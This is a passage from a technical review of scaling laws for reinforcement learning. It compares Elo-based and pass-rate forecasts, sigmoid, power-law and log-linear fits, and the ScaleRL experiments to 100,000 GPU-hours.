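The best-known rating of this kind is Elo, which chess players use. It assigns each player a number r such that player A's expected score against player B, counting a draw as half a win, is

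1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

In the Elo system, a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. The difference between two ratings is the log-odds of winning, expressed in different units. An Elo rating can therefore keep rising even though the win rate against a fixed opponent has to flatten near 100%, just as log-odds can keep rising when a pass rate flattens.

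In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 agents to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of a board. The agents used AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself. At first, more compute brought no improvement over random play. The best rating then rose by about 500 points per tenfold increase in compute until the agents played perfectly. Jones's rule of thumb for this slope is that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time (500 points per tenfold increase works out at 70%). Curves from small boards also predicted those for larger ones, where training took far more compute.

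Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found straight lines in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. In both games the slope was about 220 points per tenfold increase, less than half the slope in Hex. They could not say why it differed, but suggested the type of game or the shape of the networks as possible causes. A forecaster would therefore have to measure the slope again for a new game.

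Ratings can also mislead if all the players in the pool share the same habits. Neumann and Gros checked for this in Connect Four by rating their agents against a perfect game-solving program and deliberately weakened versions of it. The slope against model size hardly changed. In both games, though, the trend against compute stayed straight until it reached perfect play and then stopped, so the ceiling was not visible in the earlier ratings.

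### Elo for agents that play alone

StarPilot and Craftax have no opponent, so Zheng and colleagues compared agents by their returns on the same levels. They set aside 1,024 levels of each game and had every trained agent play all of them. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on a level won that level, and a tie counted as half a win for each. They computed the ratings from the win rates for every pair, setting the rating of an agent that plays at random to zero.

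In ratings based on wins, a win by one point counts as much as a win by thirty. Rescaling the returns without changing their order leaves the ratings unchanged, so uneven point values distort them much less than they distort the mean return, although the reward still affects what the agents learn.

To fit their laws, Zheng and colleagues first found good batch sizes and learning rates in small runs and extended them as power laws. Then, at each compute budget, they trained networks of several sizes, ten times each, fitted a parabola to rating against size, and took the rating at its peak. A line through the five budgets from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP gave

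- StarPilot: Elo = 241 · log₁₀ C − 3,186
- Craftax: Elo = 224 · log₁₀ C − 1,987

They tested these lines at ten and a hundred times the largest budget in the fit.

| Game | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10^18 | 1151.5 | 1110.7 | +40.8 |
| Craftax | 10^18 | 2043.0 | 2087.5 | −44.5 |
| StarPilot | 10^19 | 1392.5 | 1312.3 | +80.2 |
| Craftax | 10^19 | 2266.8 | 2185.9 | +80.9 |

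At 10^18 FLOP, one forecast was too high and the other too low. At 10^19, both were too high by about 80 rating points, a gap at which an agent with the predicted rating would beat the actual agent on about 61% of levels. The error looks larger when measured in compute. The fitted lines reach the actual ratings at about 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP in StarPilot and 4.4 × 10^18 in Craftax, so each 10^19 run did only as well as the lines predicted for a run with less than half the compute.

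The last tenfold increase in compute is the most informative. For networks sized according to the laws, the rating in StarPilot rose by 210 points between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP, fairly close to the predicted 241. In Craftax it rose by 123 points, a little over half of the predicted 224. The shortfall could be the start of a bend in the curve, or it could come from poor settings, because at 10^19 Zheng and colleagues trained only one configuration per game and extrapolated its network size, batch size and learning rate from smaller runs. They present these runs as a demonstration of how to use the laws, and results at a single budget are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

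Zheng and colleagues fitted the same kind of straight line to the mean return over the same budgets, and it forecast much worse. In StarPilot the line matched the data but extrapolated poorly. In Craftax it did not match even the data used to fit it, and its forecast for 10^18 FLOP was far off. Zheng and colleagues tried only a straight line, so a different curve might have predicted the mean return better. Their result does support the claim that Elo came much closer to a straight line than the mean return did, which helps when there are only five budgets to fit.

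### When one skill displaces another

Elo did not make every part of the Craftax curve regular. Between 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP, which of two network sizes performed better changed twice, apparently because the agents stopped fighting enemies once they had learned to enter the dungeon. They could stop because the way down from the first floor is open from the start, whereas on most floors an agent must first defeat eight enemies. Fighting on the first floor still brings rewards, and it is easier to learn than reaching a door in the middle of a mountain. The sizes of the rewards the designers chose probably matter too, since under the flat reward that Matthews and colleagues tried first, agents learned to avoid the dungeon.

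Zheng and colleagues compare this with ray interference, a problem that Schaul and colleagues named. It requires that several skills share parameters, so improving one can damage another, and that the agent learns from its own behaviour, so it learns little about skills it rarely shows.

Schaul and colleagues' smallest example has two situations, each with its own right action, and one shared parameter. If J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities of choosing correctly, the first changes at the rate

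2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

and the second at the same rate with J₁ and J₂ exchanged. The first term is the skill's own learning and the second is the interference. At J₁ = 50% and J₂ = 10%, the first skill improves at a rate of 0.10 while the second gets worse at a rate of 0.006. Once the agent has almost mastered the first skill, the interference fades. But if J₂ has fallen to 5% by the time J₁ reaches 99%, the second skill improves at a rate of only 0.004, and total performance hardly moves for a long time. With eight situations, most learning curves looked like staircases, and each step took exponentially longer than the one before. Supervised training on the two-situation task had the same interference but no plateaus.

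These plateaus are easy to miss because they occur at different times in different runs, so averaging across runs smooths them out. Schaul and colleagues stress that they are also far from universal. In Craftax, the link to ray interference remains a conjecture, because Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested whether the reversal disappears with a different learning algorithm.

The reversal is the main reason Zheng and colleagues doubt that scaling laws exist for arbitrary environments. It depended on the combination of a door's position, a rule about enemies and a particular algorithm. Another environment could have a reversal at any budget, including one larger than any run so far. In Craftax, they excluded the 10^14 FLOP runs when they fitted batch size and learning rate because of the reversal, but someone whose largest runs were at that scale could not have known to do so.

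Experiments on board games provide independent support. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained agents on Checkers and Oware and found that Elo rose with network size and then abruptly fell. Oware agents trained with other settings reached higher ratings, so the agents had not reached perfect play. In both games, many different openings lead to a small set of endings, so late positions appear unusually often in the training data. The larger networks became better at judging late positions but worse at judging the early ones, which matter more for winning.

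### What a relative rating leaves out

An Elo rating of 1,392 in StarPilot measures only how far the agent is above random play, within one group of agents and on one set of levels. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the rating has no direct connection to the task, which makes it less informative where the rewards themselves carry meaning. To show how good their largest Craftax agent was, they quoted the benchmark's own score, which their Elo law had not predicted. The agent scored 54.0%, compared with a previous published best of 20.6%.

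Ignoring the size of a win can also reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A scores 11 on six levels and 0 on four, while agent B scores 10 on all ten. A wins 60% of the levels, which gives it a lead of about 70 Elo points, but it averages 6.6 to B's 10. If failures are serious, B is the better agent. A single rating also assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C. Jones gives rock-paper-scissors as a case where this fails and the ratings are meaningless.

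For language models trained on problems with right and wrong answers, this kind of Elo would add little. Two models tie whenever both are right or both are wrong, so the better model's win rate is 50% plus half the difference between their pass rates. A model with a 50% pass rate would have a win rate of 65% against one at 20%, a lead of about 108 Elo points. A model at 95% would have a win rate of 57.5% against one at 80%, a lead of about 53 points. The second gain looks about half as large as the first, as it does in percentage points. A forecaster who wants to remove the flattening near 100% would do better to use the log-odds of the pass rate, which convert directly back into a share of problems solved.

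## Candidate curves, and why the data seldom choose between them

Most published fits of pass rates against RL compute use a power law with a ceiling, a sigmoid, or a straight line in log compute. Within the range of compute that a run covers, these curves can lie less than a percentage point apart. Beyond that range they diverge, so the forecast depends mostly on which equation the forecaster picked.

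### Three equations and their parameters

The power law with a ceiling adapts the pretraining law to a score that rises:

R = A − D/C^B

One candidate curve is R = A − D/C^B, where R is the pass rate and C is RL compute. A is the ceiling on the pass rate, D is the distance below the ceiling at one unit of compute, and B sets how fast that distance shrinks. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the distance by 10^(−B), so the distance about halves if B = 0.3. Tan and colleagues' formula for the failure rate is the special case in which the ceiling is 100%. The equation can only apply above some minimum compute, because as C approaches zero, D/C^B grows without limit and the predicted pass rate becomes negative.

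The sigmoid law, which Khatri and colleagues use, has a floor as well:

R = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the pass rate before RL and A is again the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from R0 to A, and B sets how steep the rise is. Going from 10% of the gain to 90% takes 81^(1/B) times the compute, which is 81 times if B = 1 and 9 times if B = 2.

It helps to write q for the fraction of the gain achieved so far, (R − R0)/(A − R0). The sigmoid law then becomes

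q/(1 − q) = (C/Cmid)^B

so the log-odds of q rise in a straight line against log compute. If the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 100%, q is simply the pass rate, and plotting its log-odds is enough to check the law. Otherwise the forecaster needs values for R0 and A before drawing the plot, and A is usually the thing to be found out.

The log-linear law is the simplest:

R = a + b · log₁₀ C

Here a is the pass rate at one unit of compute and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. The law has only two constants, so it is easy to fit to a short run. It has no floor or ceiling, so it predicts pass rates below zero when compute is low enough and above 100% when compute is high enough.

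### How the sigmoid turns into the other two

The sigmoid law puts the remaining distance to the ceiling at

A − R = (A − R0)/(1 + (C/Cmid)^B)

When C is much larger than Cmid, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters. Dropping it leaves

A − R ≈ (A − R0) · (Cmid/C)^B

which is the power law with the same A and B, and with D = (A − R0) · Cmid^B. The approximation overstates the remaining distance by 11% when the model has made 90% of its gain, and by 100% at the halfway point. The two laws therefore describe the same late run and different early ones.

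Around the halfway point, the sigmoid is close to a straight line. The log-odds of q rise by B for each unit of ln C, and a small rise in log-odds raises q by q(1 − q) times that amount. Multiplying by the total gain gives the slope of the pass rate:

dR/d(ln C) = (A − R0) · B · q(1 − q)

Multiplying the slope by ln 10, or about 2.3, gives the gain per tenfold increase in compute. The slope is greatest at q = 0.5. It is three quarters of that maximum at q = 0.25 and q = 0.75, and about a third at q = 0.9. Between q = 0.25 and q = 0.75, a straight line in log compute joining the two points differs from the sigmoid by less than 1% of the total gain, or less than 0.4 points if RL adds 40 points. With B = 0.5, that range covers an 81-fold increase in compute.

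Shen and colleagues derived the straight line for their chess models in this way, as a first-order approximation to the sigmoid around a reference amount of compute. The approximation showed its limits on the easiest puzzles, where their models with 200 and 680 million parameters had unusually low slopes because they were already close to the ceiling. A low slope can mean that a model learns slowly, or that it is near the bottom or top of the sigmoid.

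A run that covers only the middle of the curve cannot determine the ceiling, because the slope formula shows that the slope near the halfway point depends on the product of the total gain and B. A large gain that the model approaches slowly therefore looks like a small gain that it approaches quickly.

### Three measurements, four exact fits

Suppose a model's pass rate is 30% at 1 unit of compute, 40% at 10 and 50% at 100. The line R = 0.3 + 0.1 · log₁₀ C passes through all three points, and so does a sigmoid with a floor of 20%, a ceiling of 60%, Cmid = 10 and B = log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.48. The fraction q of the gain from floor to ceiling is 25%, 50% and 75% at the three points, so the odds q/(1 − q) are 1/3, 1 and 3. These odds triple with each tenfold increase in compute, which matches the sigmoid because 10^B = 3.

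A floor of 10% and a ceiling of 70% work equally well. The odds are then 1/2, 1 and 2, and B is about 0.30. With a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 80%, the odds are 0.6, 1 and 1.67, and B is about 0.22. These are the forecasts:

| Curve | At 1,000 | At 10,000 | At 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid from 20% to 60% | 56.0% | 58.6% | 59.8% |
| Sigmoid from 10% to 70% | 58.0% | 63.3% | 68.2% |
| Sigmoid from 0% to 80% | 58.8% | 65.8% | 74.2% |
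| Straight line | 60.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |

The four forecasts span 4 percentage points at ten times the largest measured budget and 30 points at 10,000 times. The straight line reaches 100% at 100,000 times. Doubling the compute to 200 units would do very little to distinguish the curves, because their forecasts there range from 52.3% to 53.0%.

More measurements between 1 and 100 units would not help much either. In that range, even the sigmoid with the lowest ceiling is never more than 0.4 points from the line. A developer would need a test of more than 70,000 problems for the largest gap between them to equal two standard errors. If the run were extended to 10,000 units, the gap would exceed 11 points and a few hundred problems would be enough, but the run would take a hundred times as much compute as one that stopped at 100 units.

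A power law with a ceiling cannot match these three points exactly, because under that law each tenfold increase adds a smaller gain than the one before, by a constant factor, and here both add ten points. With the ceiling set at 100%, though, the best-fitting power law is within 0.6 points of every measurement and forecasts about 74% at 1,000,000 units. If the ceiling is not capped, the fit keeps improving as the ceiling rises, because a power law with a very high ceiling and a very small B is nearly a straight line. A power law fitted to the middle of a run is therefore likely to give a ceiling that is too high. Khatri and colleagues prefer the sigmoid partly because the power law's ceiling was unstable in their longest run.

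### What the starting pass rate adds

A developer can narrow the choice of sigmoid by testing the model before RL begins. Any sigmoid that passes exactly through the three points must have its floor, R0, and its ceiling, A, equally far from 40%, so A = 0.8 − R0. Without a measured floor, the ceiling could be anywhere from just above 50% to 80%. The upper limit is 80% because R0 cannot be negative. If the model scored 10% before RL, only the sigmoid with a ceiling of 70% is left.

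This certainty disappears once the measurements contain any noise. If the floor stays at 10% but the last measurement is 51% instead of 50%, the ceiling of the sigmoid through the three points rises from 70% to 81%, and the forecast for 1,000,000 units is 77%. If the last measurement is 49%, the ceiling falls to 62.5% and the forecast is 62%. A one-point error could easily arise by chance on a test of 500 problems, where the standard error of a pass rate near 50% is about 2.2 points.

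Fixing the floor also assumes that the whole run follows one sigmoid. Khatri and colleagues usually exclude the earliest part of a run from their fits, because it often departs from the later curve. If the first updates bring a quick gain that isn't part of the later sigmoid, that sigmoid's floor is higher than the original model's score, and using that score as R0 distorts the other constants. The starting score also doesn't rule out the straight line, because a logarithmic axis has no point for zero compute at which to compare them.

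### Curves with breaks

All three equations assume that a run has at most one change of character. In 2023 Caballero and others proposed a more flexible form, the broken neural scaling law, for curves that change slope several times. It describes an error measure y, such as the failure rate:

y = a + b · C^(−c₀) · (1 + (C^(c₁)/d₁)^(1/|f₁|))^(−f₁) · …

The last factor appears once for each break, with its own constants. On logarithmic axes, y minus its limit a forms straight segments joined by smooth bends. The first segment falls with slope c₀. The first bend is where C^(c₁) equals d₁. The slope changes there by c₁, getting steeper if f₁ is positive and shallower if it is negative. The size of f₁ sets how gradual the bend is.

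The simpler laws are special cases. With no breaks, the formula is the power law with a ceiling of 1 − a. With one break, a flat first segment (c₀ = 0) and f₁ = 1, it becomes

y = (1 − A) + (A − R0)/(1 + (C/Cmid)^B)

which is the sigmoid law written for failures. A sigmoid is thus a broken law with one break, between a flat stretch and a power law. A law with two breaks could follow the same path and then speed up, if for instance the model picked up a new skill, or flatten earlier than the sigmoid does.

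*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the broken law to several inputs at once, such as model size, amount of data and number of training steps. Its formula adds a separate limit for each input that can hold performance back. It also has terms that work against learning, so it can describe a score that gets worse when a model trains too long on too few examples or with too high a learning rate. The three simpler laws never turn downwards. Modelling a decline could matter in RL, since Cheng, Xie and colleagues saw overfitting when they trained on only 500 problems.

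The unified law extrapolated better than five alternatives on 14 of 23 image-recognition tasks, and on 8 of 9 language tasks it extrapolated better than the alternatives that applied. Three of the alternatives were cut-down versions of the law that can approximate the same curves, so its flexibility alone doesn't explain the advantage. In one test of common-sense reasoning, the simplest version had a typical extrapolation error of about 30%, compared with 1.2% for the full law, although another cut-down version did slightly better than the full law. Caballero and colleagues attribute the advantage to the way the full formula builds in particular kinds of transition.

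They also prove that, with enough breaks, each of these formulas can approximate any continuous positive curve over a limited range. Taking logarithms turns the broken law into a small neural network in which each break is one hidden unit, and such networks are known to have this property. A close fit from a law with many breaks is therefore no evidence that the law is right. To choose the number of breaks, Caballero and colleagues set aside some of the larger-scale points and keep the number that predicts them best.

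No such test can find a break that lies far beyond the data. Caballero and colleagues show this with a toy task in which a network sees 40 bits and must learn that the answer depends on four of them. The error doesn't visibly improve for the first few hundred training steps, and then it falls. Their law extrapolated this curve well when each point was an average over more than 100 training runs. They then simulated the curve without noise, as if they had unlimited runs to average. Even then, the law predicted what came after a break only if some of the fitted points lay close enough to that break.

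Their only evidence from RL is one plot for the game StarPilot, based on Hilton and colleagues' data, with no competing formula for comparison. A law with two or more breaks has too many constants to be practical for forecasting from a single language-model training run with a few dozen measurements. It is more useful as a reminder that a curve that has been smooth so far may still bend later.

### One test, two answers

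Cheng and colleagues compared the straight line and the sigmoid on two runs that began from the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base. One run trained on 48,000 maths problems, and the other added 5,000 programming problems. They tested both runs on five benchmarks, three in maths, one in programming and one in planning, and fitted both curves to the results up to step 200. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the total GPU-hours.

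Up to step 200, the two laws were often nearly indistinguishable. Cheng and colleagues report an R² above 0.99 on average for both. That figure seems to refer to fits to the average score over the five benchmarks, because the individual fits had R² between 0.85 and 0.99, with a mean of about 0.93. Averaging smooths out fluctuations in single benchmarks, so a good fit to the average is weak evidence that either law describes any one of them well.

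After step 200, the maths run followed the straight line more closely. The maths-and-code run bent as the sigmoid predicts, and the line increasingly overestimated its scores. Different curves therefore fit the two runs better, even though both runs used the same model, the same algorithm and largely the same problems. There was only one run of each kind, so it is unclear whether the programming problems caused the difference or whether the other curve could have fit better if either run were repeated.

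How well each law fitted the earlier scores was a poor guide to which would predict the later ones better. In the maths run, the sigmoid had the higher R² on four of the five benchmarks, yet the later scores stayed closer to the line. In the maths-and-code run, the line fitted the planning benchmark slightly better up to step 200, but the sigmoid predicted the scores after that better. These differences in R² were small, mostly one or two hundredths. The sigmoid also had three free constants and the line had two, so we would expect the sigmoid to fit slightly better even if it was the wrong law.

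The table shows how quickly the two laws diverge, using the fitted constants that Cheng and colleagues publish for the maths run on AIME 2024. The original model scored 14.3% on this set of 30 competition problems. The first row is near the end of the fitted range.

| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 4,200 | 34% | 34% |
| 8,400 | 35% | 38% |
| 42,000 | 36% | 47% |
| 420,000 | 36% | 60% |

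Doubling the compute separates the forecasts by about three points, more than in the three-point example, because this sigmoid has already made 88% of its gain by the end of the fitted range. With 32 attempts at each problem, sampling noise gives the score a standard error of up to 1.5 points, so a single measurement at 8,400 GPU-hours could only just distinguish the two forecasts. A measurement at 42,000 GPU-hours would distinguish them easily, but neither run went that far.

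Some of the fitted ceilings are plainly artefacts. For the maths run, the sigmoid fitted to scores on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench had a ceiling of 100%, the highest value the fit allowed, and a halfway point at more than a million GPU-hours, although the run had used about 4,000. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the ceiling was also 100%, and the halfway point was near the end of the fitted range. Cheng and colleagues warn that such values describe the shape of the fitted curve and don't establish where performance would level off.

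Another check is to change the unit of compute. Cheng and colleagues repeated the fits with training steps instead of GPU-hours. Over these runs, GPU-hours rose roughly as a power of the number of steps. If that relation were exact, a sigmoid in one unit would be a sigmoid in the other, with a different B and the same ceiling. Nine of the ten ceilings moved by three points or less, but for the maths-and-code run on LiveCodeBench, the ceiling was 48.5% in GPU-hours and 38.0% in steps. The model had started at 29.4%, so switching from GPU-hours to steps more than halved the estimated total gain, even though both fits used the same scores.

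### Deriving both laws from one equation

Cheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why both laws fit. They treat each answer as two choices, first a strategy and then the steps that carry it out. To obtain the scaling laws, they make several strong assumptions:

- There is one training problem, and the model learns from exact gradients, without the noise of sampling.
- After some point in training, the model carries out every valid strategy equally well, so only its choice of strategy still changes.
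- At that point, the valid strategies are equally likely to be chosen, and so are the invalid ones.
- The penalty for drifting away from the original model is very small.

The whole state of training then comes down to one number, the probability u that the model picks a valid strategy. It changes at the rate

du/dt = k · [u(1 − u)]²

where k is a constant and t is training time, which stands in for compute. One factor of u(1 − u) is the strength of the learning signal, as in Schaul and colleagues' minimal task. The other converts a change in log-odds into a change in probability. Integrating gives the time needed to go from a starting probability p to u:

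k · t = H(u) − H(p), where H(u) = (2u − 1)/(u(1 − u)) + 2 ln(u/(1 − u))

This curve is neither a sigmoid in log compute nor a straight line. To get from the training problem to a benchmark, Cheng and colleagues also assume that training shifts the choice of strategy in a helpful direction on every benchmark question and doesn't change how well the model carries out a strategy. They prove that, as u rises from a to b, the benchmark score stays within a constant times (b − a)² of some sigmoid and of some straight line. Halving the interval therefore cuts the bound to about a quarter.

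Cheng and colleagues write that the bounds stay below 1% for intervals of up to 30 points, but their appendix gives larger values. In one example there, u rises from 65% to 95%, and the bounds are 4.9 points for the sigmoid and 1.75 for the line. The benchmark score rises by only about five points, so even the smaller bound allows an error of about a third of the gain. These are upper limits, and the actual error of the best sigmoid or line may be much smaller.

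A quadratic error bound also isn't specific to RL, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough interval, and the error of the best straight line shrinks with the square of the interval's length. The theorems add the size of the constants for this model of training. They give no reason to prefer the line or the sigmoid, and they don't apply to scores before a or after b.

A local approximation to this equation can extrapolate badly. Suppose u starts at 10%. By the formula for H, going from 30% to 60% takes 1.54 times the compute. A straight line in log compute through those two points stays within 3 percentage points of the true curve between them. At twice the compute needed to reach 60%, the true value is 92% and the line gives 108%. At ten times the compute needed to reach 60%, the true value is 99% and the line gives 220%. A sigmoid with a floor of 0% and a ceiling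 of 100%, drawn through the same two points, gives 92% and 99.9% at those compute levels.

The sigmoid does so well here because its floor and ceiling are correct from the start. In this model of training, a valid strategy always ends up with nearly all the probability. In a real run, the ceiling is unknown, and the theorem doesn't supply it. Cheng and colleagues note that the fitted floor in their theorem need not equal the original model's score, and the fitted ceiling need not equal the score after unlimited training. But in their experiments they fixed the floor at the original model's score, which is a sensible way to reduce the number of free constants but doesn't follow from the theory.

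Late in training, the exact solution approaches a power law with a ceiling, because the distance to the ceiling, 1 − u, is close to 1/(kt). On a benchmark question that responds more weakly to training, that distance shrinks as a smaller power of compute. The same equation therefore gives a nearly straight line over a short middle stretch and a power law at the end, so a forecaster has to know which part the run has reached.

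Training on thousands of problems makes this harder to tell. Suppose that each problem has its own steep S-curve and that the halfway points are spread evenly over four orders of magnitude of compute. The average pass rate then rises in a nearly straight line, by about 25 points per tenfold increase in compute, although no single problem does. It flattens once the model reaches the hardest problems. A straight line can therefore last much longer for a whole benchmark than for one problem, and how long it lasts depends on the difficulty of the problems the model has yet to solve. A developer can get some idea of this from the pass rates on individual problems, but not from the average alone.

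## The sigmoid fit tested to 100,000 GPU-hours

The largest public test of an RL forecast is the study by Khatri and colleagues, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. They wanted to predict from short runs which training recipe would do best in a long one. They called their chosen recipe ScaleRL, trained a model with it for 100,000 GPU-hours, and compared the second half of that run with a sigmoid fitted to the first half.

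### Models, problems and measurements

Most of the runs used a model with 8 billion parameters. One of the longest used Meta's Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many specialised sub-networks and uses only some of them for each token. Scout uses about 17 billion parameters per token.

The problems came from Polaris-53K, a public set of about 53,000 maths problems. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 at random for testing and trained on the rest. A standard training step used 48 problems with sixteen attempts at each (768 in total), so one pass through the training problems took about 1,000 steps, and longer runs repeated them. The curves therefore measure the effect of more training on a fixed set of problems, not the effect of adding new ones.

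Every 100 steps, the model attempted each of the 1,000 held-out problems sixteen times. With 16,000 attempts, the standard error of a pass rate near 64% is at most about 0.4 percentage points, so each measurement is precise.

### Fitting the curve

Khatri and colleagues found it difficult to fit the sigmoid's ceiling A, steepness B and halfway point Cmid together, so they used a grid search. They tried ceilings from 45% to 80% in steps of half a percentage point, paired each with 100 values of Cmid between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours, and fitted B for each pair. They kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

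The fit usually excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the problems at the standard batch size. The score rises quickly and almost linearly during that pass, and follows a sigmoid only afterwards. The cutoff is a rule of thumb. A later one left too few measurements, and an earlier one often added noise.

To see how much the result depends on chance, the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model three times with the same recipe. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 1.5 points in either direction, and they adopted two points as their margin of error. When two recipes had ceilings within two points of each other, they treated the ceilings as equal, refitted both curves with the average ceiling and compared the values of B. Three runs are few for estimating a margin, and all three used the standard batch size and answer length, so the margin could be wider for other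 settings.

### The forecast and its rival

For the longest run, Khatri and colleagues increased the batch from 768 attempts to 2,048 and trained for 7,400 steps. They fitted a sigmoid to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours and got a ceiling of 64.5%, with B = 1.70 and Cmid = 10,909. From 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, the pass rates closely followed this curve. For Scout, they fitted a sigmoid to the first 16,000 GPU-hours, got a ceiling of 71%, and continued training to 45,000. The later scores again stayed close to the forecast.

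The estimated ceiling depended heavily on the functional form. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law and a sigmoid to the same data from the 8-billion-parameter run. With the fit starting at 1,500 GPU-hours, the power law gave a ceiling of 100% and the sigmoid gave 64.5%. When they started it at 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 74% and the sigmoid's did not change. The power law gave about the right ceiling only when they fitted it to a late part of the run alone, such as the data from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

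The early data cause this. According to the fitted sigmoid, the model had made 3% of its total gain by 1,500 GPU-hours and 21% by 5,000, and the curve was still steepening on a logarithmic compute axis. A power law with a ceiling always flattens on that axis, so it can fit the slow start only by approaching a very high ceiling slowly. Dropping the early data removes some of the steepening part, which lowers the fitted ceiling.

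The grid search could not have returned a ceiling above 80%, which slightly favours the sigmoid in this comparison, but the best value was well inside the grid, so the limit probably made no difference. The sigmoid's ceiling also hardly moved when Khatri and colleagues included the first 1,500 GPU-hours. When they fitted the whole run, up to 100,000 GPU-hours, the ceiling rose slightly to 65.5% and B fell to 1.56, which means a slower approach to the ceiling. The change was within the margin of error.

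### Choices that raise the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues first changed a baseline recipe one part at a time. Two of the changes substantially raised the fitted ceiling, and both concern a mismatch between the model that writes the answers and the model that learns from them.

In a standard run, 64 chips generate answers while 16 others update the model. By the time an answer is used in an update, the model has changed a little. The algorithm corrects for this with a ratio for each token, equal to the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated it. GRPO and a variant called DAPO ignore a token if an update has already pushed this ratio past a set limit. CISPO, an alternative loss from MiniMax, caps the ratio but still uses every token for learning. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole answer. CISPO and GSPO both had much higher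 ceilings than DAPO.

The other change was to numerical precision. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities even for identical models, which distorts the ratios. Computing the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs reduces the error. In the baseline comparison, this raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%.

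After combining the best choices into ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues reverted one component at a time to its original setting and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings were now all within two points of each other. Even reverting to DAPO or to the lower precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling.

The size of the effect evidently depends on the rest of the recipe. The precision fix helps most with GRPO-type and DAPO-type losses, which are sensitive to errors in the ratios, and ScaleRL no longer uses such a loss. A nine-point gain measured in one recipe can shrink to almost nothing in another, so a forecaster cannot add up the gains from separate experiments. Khatri and colleagues kept the precision fix anyway, partly because Scout did better with it.

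The early experiments are also weaker evidence about ceilings than the later ones. Many of them lasted only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Excluding the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and with a measurement every 100 steps, fewer than 20 points remain for fitting three constants. The best-performing recipes ran for longer, but they were often compared with a baseline that could not run as long.

A larger batch or a higher token limit per answer raised the ceiling in the long runs too. The ceiling was 61% for standard ScaleRL and 64.5% with the larger batch. Keeping the standard batch but raising the limit from 14,000 to about 32,000 tokens per answer also gave 64.5%. Both gains slightly exceed the two-point margin.

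### Choices that mainly change the speed

Other components changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. In the reverse experiment, B was 2.01 for ScaleRL and 1.77 with the DAPO loss. Going from 50% to 90% of the total gain takes 9^(1/B) times the compute, which would be 3.0 times for ScaleRL and 3.5 times for the DAPO version.

PipelineRL also saved a lot of compute. In the older setup, the system generates a large batch of answers and then updates the model several times, and some chips sit idle until the longest answers are finished. With PipelineRL, the chips keep generating and receive the updated model as soon as it is ready, even in the middle of an answer. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), a newsletter post about the study, puts the throughput gain from such methods at more than 4x over standard implementations.

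It can be hard to tell whether a design choice raises the ceiling or only speeds up progress toward it. In their main comparison, Khatri and colleagues found similar ceilings for PipelineRL and the older arrangement, but in an appendix they describe PipelineRL as one of the few choices that shift the ceiling. They also found a higher ceiling after permanently removing problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time. Yet their conference slides list both choices under training efficiency. When two ceilings differ by little more than the margin of error, a fit to a short run can't reliably distinguish a higher ceiling from faster progress toward the same one.

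The same slides warn that training for longer won't fix a recipe with a low ceiling. This is sound advice if the fitted ceiling is right, but for the many recipes that became unstable before levelling off, the ceiling is an extrapolation.

### How early leaders fall behind

A recipe can lead for a long time and still have the lower ceiling. The batch-size experiment is a good example because Khatri and colleagues published the constants for both curves. For the standard batch, the constants are A = 61%, B = 1.92 and Cmid = 2,542. The constants don't include the starting pass rate, so the table assumes 30% for both runs.

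| GPU-hours | 768 attempts per step | 2,048 attempts per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 54% | 37% |
| 16,000 | 60% | 53% |
| 50,000 | 61% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

On these assumptions, the larger batch overtakes the smaller one at about 38,000 GPU-hours. A developer who compared scores at 16,000 GPU-hours would choose the smaller batch, which is about seven points ahead at that point. Comparing fitted ceilings is meant to prevent this mistake.

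We can't be sure it would have done so here. At 16,000 GPU-hours, the larger-batch run had made only 66% of its eventual gain, and a ceiling estimated that early depends heavily on the assumed curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted the run up to 50,000 GPU-hours. If the starting rate was near 30%, the larger batch was already ahead by then, and the measured scores alone would have been enough to answer the question. If the starting rate was near zero, the larger batch would not have moved ahead until about 57,000 GPU-hours, and the forecast would have been more useful.

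Longer answers show the same pattern. The model with the limit of about 32,000 tokens improved more slowly at first, because each attempt used more compute, but it eventually overtook the one with shorter answers.

### Runs that leave their curves

A fitted sigmoid describes a recipe only while training remains stable. The baseline recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Individual improvements extended this to about 5,000 GPU-hours with a better limit for DAPO's ratios, 6,000 with the precision fix and 7,000 with CISPO. In a separate comparison of published recipes, Khatri and colleagues' version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours.

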